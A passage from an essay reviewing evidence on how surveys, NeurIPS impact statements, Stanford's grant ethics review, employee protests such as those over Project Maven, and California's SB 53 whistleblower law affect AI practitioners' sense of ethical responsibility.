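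Interviewing the same people twice rules out the possibility that newcomers with different views had replaced the earlier interviewees. But roughly half of the first-round interviewees apparently did not return, and people who found the subject tiresome had less reason to. The 26 who returned had also gained three years of experience, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Any of these could have affected the answers, so the comparison can't show that law or company policy caused the shift. Taking ethics more seriously may not have made their decisions easier, because people who care a great deal can still be unsure what to do when they see good arguments on both sides.

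In *Technical challenges and perception* (2023), Marie Oldfield repeated a fairness survey that Kenneth Holstein and colleagues had published in 2019, to learn whether new laws and official bodies had helped practitioners. A larger share of respondents than in the earlier survey said their teams prioritized fairness, which Oldfield suggests could reflect a general change among practitioners.

Oldfield's sample is too small to show a change from the earlier survey by Holstein and colleagues. Holstein and colleagues had 267 respondents, while Oldfield had 21 after advertising to more than 2,000 people. About 45% of the 21 said they prioritised fairness, but even if they had been a random sample, the true figure could have been from about 23% to 68%. Half of Oldfield's respondents worked at firms with fewer than 250 employees, whereas many of the earlier respondents worked at very large ones.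 Some practitioners declined to answer because they thought their employers would disapprove, and Oldfield ran no statistical tests.

The survey is more useful for the reasons people gave for prioritising fairness:

| Reason | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| To improve products and services | 95% |
| To avoid breaking the law | 68% |
| A sense of ethical responsibility | 60% |
| To avoid a public relations disaster | 58% |
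| To avoid seeming unfair to customers | 50% |
| To show the public that they prioritise fairness | 40% |

These figures don't support Oldfield's conclusion that practitioners mainly want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Nearly everyone mentioned quality, and ethical responsibility came slightly ahead of public relations. Respondents may have described their motives generously. But they could give several reasons, and at least 28% must have named both the law and ethical responsibility, so the same person can fear breaking the law and feel a sense of duty.

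Despite the higher priority, a smaller share of respondents than in 2019 considered fairness when collecting data, even though more had some control over that data. Oldfield adds that regulation has left practitioners with "indecision and overwhelm". The survey offers little support for this, because only two people answered the question about what might limit AI in their business, though both named regulation. The problem is still plausible for a small firm with no lawyers.

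### A paragraph about society in every paper

Laws about products rarely apply to researchers who publish general methods, but publication rules affect nearly all of them because they need to get papers accepted. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

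Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the organisers promised on one official page not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, but warned on another that the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably have concluded that writing candidly carried some risk and little benefit.

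In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, giving researchers a rare chance to see how a large part of the field responded to the same request. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model, was 4,337 words.

About 10% of papers opted out of including a statement. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. This matches what Widder and Nafus heard from upstream researchers, who saw few consequences as theirs to consider. Yet three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement even though it was optional. The rule got many upstream researchers to write about consequences they might otherwise never have mentioned.

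The statements varied greatly. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of them closely and found that some listed only benefits, while others described technical effects, such as a more reliable system, without explaining what these would mean for people. One team called ethical problems with real data an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect" of its work, but another worked through the consequences for parole decisions in detail. Ashurst and colleagues found that words for "positive" appeared more often than words for "negative", on average 4.6 times per statement compared with 3.6. This measure is crude because "we foresee no negative effects" counts as a use of "negative".

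Nanayakkara and colleagues also describe a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. The respondents tended to see the statement as a "burden", and most spent less than two hours on it. That is enough time to notice an obvious misuse, but not to find out how the people affected would see it.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. It introduced a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the paper discussed possible harm to society. NeurIPS still requires the checklist in its 2026 handbook, and tells authors that they don't need a separate section on impact but should still consider possible harms (NeurIPS, 2026). In one track, it reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

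A good argument for this leniency is that punishing honest answers would teach authors to give dishonest ones. But it also lets authors admit, with little consequence, that they ignored the question. The handbook is stricter about weapons. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, even if the paper reflects on its ethics.

Authors also usually write the statement late, when the research is finished and the deadline is close. *That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports on interviews with 20 researchers from several branches of computer science, who generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were an academic culture that rewards fast progress and frequent publication, and the lack of a formal process. The study did not test the NeurIPS rule, but it suggests that a rule would have more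 effect if it applied earlier, when researchers could still change their plans.

### No statement, no grant

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in PNAS in 2021, required applicants to a large AI grant programme to explain how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the explanation and could ask for changes. Projects received funding only after the review was complete.

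The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who gave their views afterwards were willing to go through the review again, and 15 of them (58%) said it had influenced the design of their project.

This is better evidence of changed conduct than a paragraph in a finished paper, because a researcher can still alter a project at the proposal stage. But the researchers were reporting to the people who had created the review, and there was no comparison group. With only 26 answers, the true share could be between 37% and 77%. "Influenced the design" could mean anything from one extra consultation to a different research question.

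The review seems to depend little on a researcher's character, because even someone who cares only about the grant has to discuss the project's risks with an informed outsider who can send the proposal back. The same kind of review would be harder to set up in a company, where the people who approve a project's budget usually want the product.

### Project Maven

Organised protest works differently because it begins with employees who already feel responsible. In 2017 Google started work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. Many employees learned about it early in 2018. By April more than 3,000 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel the project and publish a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war.

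Google replied that the work was not for offensive purposes and that the software only flagged images for people to review. In their letter, the signatories did not accept that this made others responsible for the consequences, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing military work anyway. They were therefore rejecting two of the most common reasons engineers give interviewers for not being responsible: that the customer decides and that someone else would do the work.

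In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had won much of what they asked for in about three months, but not all of it. Google completed the existing contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

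Not all of the results lasted. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making them. A company's managers can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and by then many of the people who fought for it may have left.

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes the protesters' successes to a strong shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because companies were competing for a small number of skilled people. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, examines the grounds on which workers claim a say. Some are subject to the technology themselves, some claim a right to control what their labour produces, and some know the system well enough to see dangers that managers miss.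 The Maven letter relied mainly on the second ground, since its signatories claimed a say over the use of their work even when they had no special knowledge of drones.

This is a broader view of an engineer's role than most interview studies report, but not everyone at Google held it. Fewer than one in twenty employees had signed by April. The rest may have agreed with the project, been afraid to sign, or not thought about it.

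Bargaining power was also uneven. A sought-after engineer with savings risked much less by protesting than a colleague whose visa depended on the job. The Intercept reported in 2019 that online workers had labelled images for Maven for as little as a dollar an hour without knowing what the images were for. These workers could not object to the system because they did not know they were helping to build it.

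### Staff protest since 2024

Later protests have met more resistance. In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract continued, and Google dismissed 28 people within days. Organisers later put the total at about 50. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts.

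After the dismissals, anyone at Google who was considering a protest had to take the risk of being fired seriously. The difference from 2018 doesn't prove that employees had lost their power, because an occupation is more disruptive than a letter and Google said it had dismissed people for their conduct.

Microsoft employees also protested about the company's work for Israel, and it dismissed several of them in 2025. That September, the company cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft credited the newspaper. The protests may have added to the pressure, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

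In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, a competitor that had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories wanted their own employers to refuse as well. Acting together across rival companies was a new tactic, and an engineer who worries that a rival will do whatever her company won't has good reason to use it. Their demand was also narrower than the Maven letter's, because they objected to two uses of AI and not to military work in general.

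Some protests have concerned the right to speak out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevented criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting danger, and not to retaliate against people who went public when other routes had failed. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who signed by name, had earlier refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares. Few people could afford to take that risk, and engineers who can't may feel just as responsible as those who can.

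### Legal protection for warnings

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally protects some AI employees who report danger. Ordinary whistleblower law usually requires an employee to believe that the employer broke a rule. SB 53 also covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if no rule has been broken. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

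The company may not punish the employee for reporting the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Without them, an engineer can't tell whether anyone has looked into the problem.

SB 53's protection does not cover a warning to a journalist or a public letter like the one about Maven. It also applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A machine learning engineer who notices something alarming in a training run, but has no safety duties, may have to rely on more general employment law. The law thus repeats the division of labour that leads engineers to think of safety as a specialist's job. The restriction reduces reports from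 people who don't understand what they have seen, but it also excludes some of the people most likely to see a problem first.

There are no official figures yet on how often people have used these protections, but the attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. A low number will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that there was little to report, that internal channels worked, or that people were still afraid to come forward.

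### Speed, durability and self-image

Protest can bring results much faster than legislation. Google gave up the Maven contract within about three months of the project becoming widely known among staff, while the GDPR took more than six years from the first proposal to when it began to apply. But Google could withdraw its pledge by editing a web page and NeurIPS could drop its statement after one conference, whereas changing the GDPR requires agreement between European institutions.

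The effects on how engineers see themselves are harder to compare. Protesters clearly think they should answer for how others use their work, but most of them probably thought so before they signed anything. Nobody surveyed Google's staff before and after Maven, so we don't know whether colleagues who only watched changed their minds. Law also applies to those colleagues, and the evidence on privacy suggests that they come to regard a legally required task as part of the job, though they don't always come to care about its purpose. Stanford's approach looks more promising for a conference or a funder than a compulsory paragraph, since over half of the researchers who gave their views said it had affected their plans.

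Employee protest can also help bring about legal change. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter wanted an anonymous channel for warnings, and about a year and a half later California required the largest developers to provide one. The signatories also asked for protection for all current and former employees, but the law protected only those whose job descriptions already included safety.
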